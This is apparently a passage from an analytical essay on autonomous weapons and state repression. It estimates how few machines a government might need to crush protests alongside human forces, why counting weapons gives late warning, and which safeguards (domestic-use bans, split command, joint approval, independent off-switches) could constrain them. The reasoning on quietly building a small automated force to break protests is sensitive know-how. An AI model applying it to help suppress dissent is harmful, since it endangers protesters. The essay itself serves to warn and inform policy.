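In the least demanding case in the example, the government needs 10,000 machines and 20,000 support staff, so two-thirds of the force is human. If C then falls to 1,000, H again determines the total, which is 5,000 machines and 20,000 staff. The human share rises to four-fifths because the number of staff stays the same while the number of machines falls.

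The formula assumes that those people always come to work. If half of them stayed away, the government would need 40,000 on the payroll to have 20,000 working, and it could not replace skilled technicians as quickly as riflemen. But technicians may be less likely than riflemen to refuse, because a mechanic does not see the crowd and can believe that somebody else is responsible for what the machine does.

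The reader's comment under Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) gives another reason to expect less refusal. Remote operators could work unarmed in a few central places, where a small number of armed loyalists could control many of them. An unarmed mutineer is easier to arrest, but operators who work close together can also see who else is hesitating, as soldiers could in the barracks of Petrograd.

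Commanders can refuse as well, but automation might make them easier to replace. Xu Qinxian argued at his trial that his soldiers would have enforced martial law whether or not he led them, and as Torigian notes, they did enter Beijing without him. His superiors still had to make sure the 38th Group Army would follow someone else. With machines, a new commander would need only the access codes. Refusal at the top, like the one that ended Ceaușescu's rule, would still be harder to overcome.

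A government could replace only its least reliable units with machines, much as South Korea relied on paratroopers and Syria on the Defence Companies. Iran may have relied partly on Iraqi militiamen. Witnesses describe their presence in the Kurdish city of Sanandaj in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026). Iran International reported that the Guards' foreign operations branch and its allied militias had played a central role in the killings, but outsiders have not confirmed that.

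In a force that combines soldiers and machines, the number of machines needed depends on how many soldiers would refuse orders. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government needs all 60,000 of its soldiers and expects 5% to disobey. It would need 3,000 machines to replace them one for one. Many soldiers who would not shoot at a crowd would still stand at a checkpoint, so fewer might refuse orders if machines did the killing. A modest number of machines could then decide the outcome, but only as part of a large human force. This claim is weaker than the claim that a small automated force could break mass protest by itself, and it fits the historical cases much better.

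### Why counting machines gives late warning

A government that needed as many machines to break a protest as it once needed soldiers would take years to build them, and outsiders could see the buildup. If a few thousand are enough, a police force might buy them for ordinary reasons, and nobody would notice anything unusual until it used them against protesters.

Counting is also hard because a machine need not look like a weapon to be used as one. Forethought stresses that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended use. An inventory of weapons would omit general-purpose robots that a government might quickly convert into a military force, and civilian drone factories that might switch to making armed drones.

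Changes in who may give orders to armed machines, and for what purpose, could give earlier warning. A government might repeal a ban on using the machines at home, move control of them from a ministry to the ruler's office, remove an officer's power to stop them, or shut out independent inspectors. It can do any of these long before a protest and without buying any machines. In an open country, such changes usually leave traces in laws, budgets and contracts. Forethought recommends that independent people outside the government know who is using AI systems in high-stakes settings and for what, and that the law protect whistleblowers who report abuse.

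Outsiders are much less likely to see the danger once a crisis has begun. On 12 January 2026, four days after the mass killing in Iran started, The Soufan Center's *Iran Protests Build Despite Regime Crackdown* (2026) described the demonstrations as still expanding and suggested that security personnel might be hesitating to use massive force, but the number of recorded protests had already fallen sharply. The mistake is understandable during a communications shutdown, but it concerned r, the quantity that matters most for predicting whether a government will fall.

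A crackdown carried out by machines would also be harder to investigate afterwards. Wu published the names of more than 2,000 officers and soldiers involved in the Beijing crackdown, partly by using what veterans had said in online chat. Machines would leave no such accounts, so the best evidence would be electronic logs, which the government would control unless somebody had required it to keep copies elsewhere.

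### Rules on domestic use, command and access

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that existing military AI systems only follow instructions and leave human operators to make sure orders are legal. The perfect obedience in the example is therefore a design choice. Forethought wants fully autonomous weapons to refuse illegal orders instead, which would deliberately put r below 1 for some orders. It also wants several independent teams to test the weapons in a very wide range of situations before anyone deploys them.

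Such machines would protect protesters only where the law does. China's leaders declared martial law before the army shot its way into Beijing, and Iran's National Security Council reportedly gave the order to end the protests without restraint. A machine that followed its government's interpretation of the law might have fired in both countries. Forethought also admits it is unclear what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

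A ban on domestic use avoids some of these difficulties, since it applies whether or not the order is legal. But the version Forethought tentatively proposes would still allow autonomous weapons to act against foreign invaders inside the country. That exception could be dangerous, because Iran's government routinely describes protesters as agents of foreign enemies. American law has a similar weakness. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the army from enforcing civilian law without express authority, but the Insurrection Act gives the president that authority during an uprising.

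Forethought offers two designs for command. One puts small groups of machines under separate junior officers, so that a general can use a large force only if many people pass on the order. The other lets a large group of machines act together but requires several officials to approve, possibly with a court able to veto an unlawful order.

Beijing suggests how joint approval might work. Four days after martial law began, Yang Shangkun remarked that some people in the military thought a valid order needed signatures from him, Deng and Zhao Ziyang. Zhao had refused to enforce martial law. If the army's equipment had needed his approval to move, he would have had a veto that he lacked in practice. But his colleagues removed him from office within weeks, and his successor could have signed. Joint approval would therefore be more likely to delay a determined ruler than to stop him. A delay can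 still matter, as it did in Leipzig, where the march was nearly over by the time Berlin called back.

Rules on access and supply are meant to stop one person or company from secretly controlling the machines. Forethought recommends buying the machines from several suppliers and fitting each with a human-controlled off-switch that does not depend on the machine's own AI. The switch helps against a ruler who is using the machines as intended only if someone else has access to it.

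Police forces already work under some rules of this kind. A 2021 California law requires them to get approval from their local governing body before acquiring or using military equipment, including remotely controlled vehicles, and to publish each year how many items they own. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let the police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. They reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry, and neither vote changed the number of robots the city owned.

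All of these rules need a legislature, a court or a public that can enforce them, and Forethought says its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies. The rules would have done little in Uzbekistan in 2005. But an autocrat who buys machines abroad depends on the seller for parts, repairs and software updates. Some of the support staff are then foreigners whom the autocrat does not employ, and their governments can order them to stop work. That check would last only until the autocrat's own engineers could replace them or another country offered to sell.
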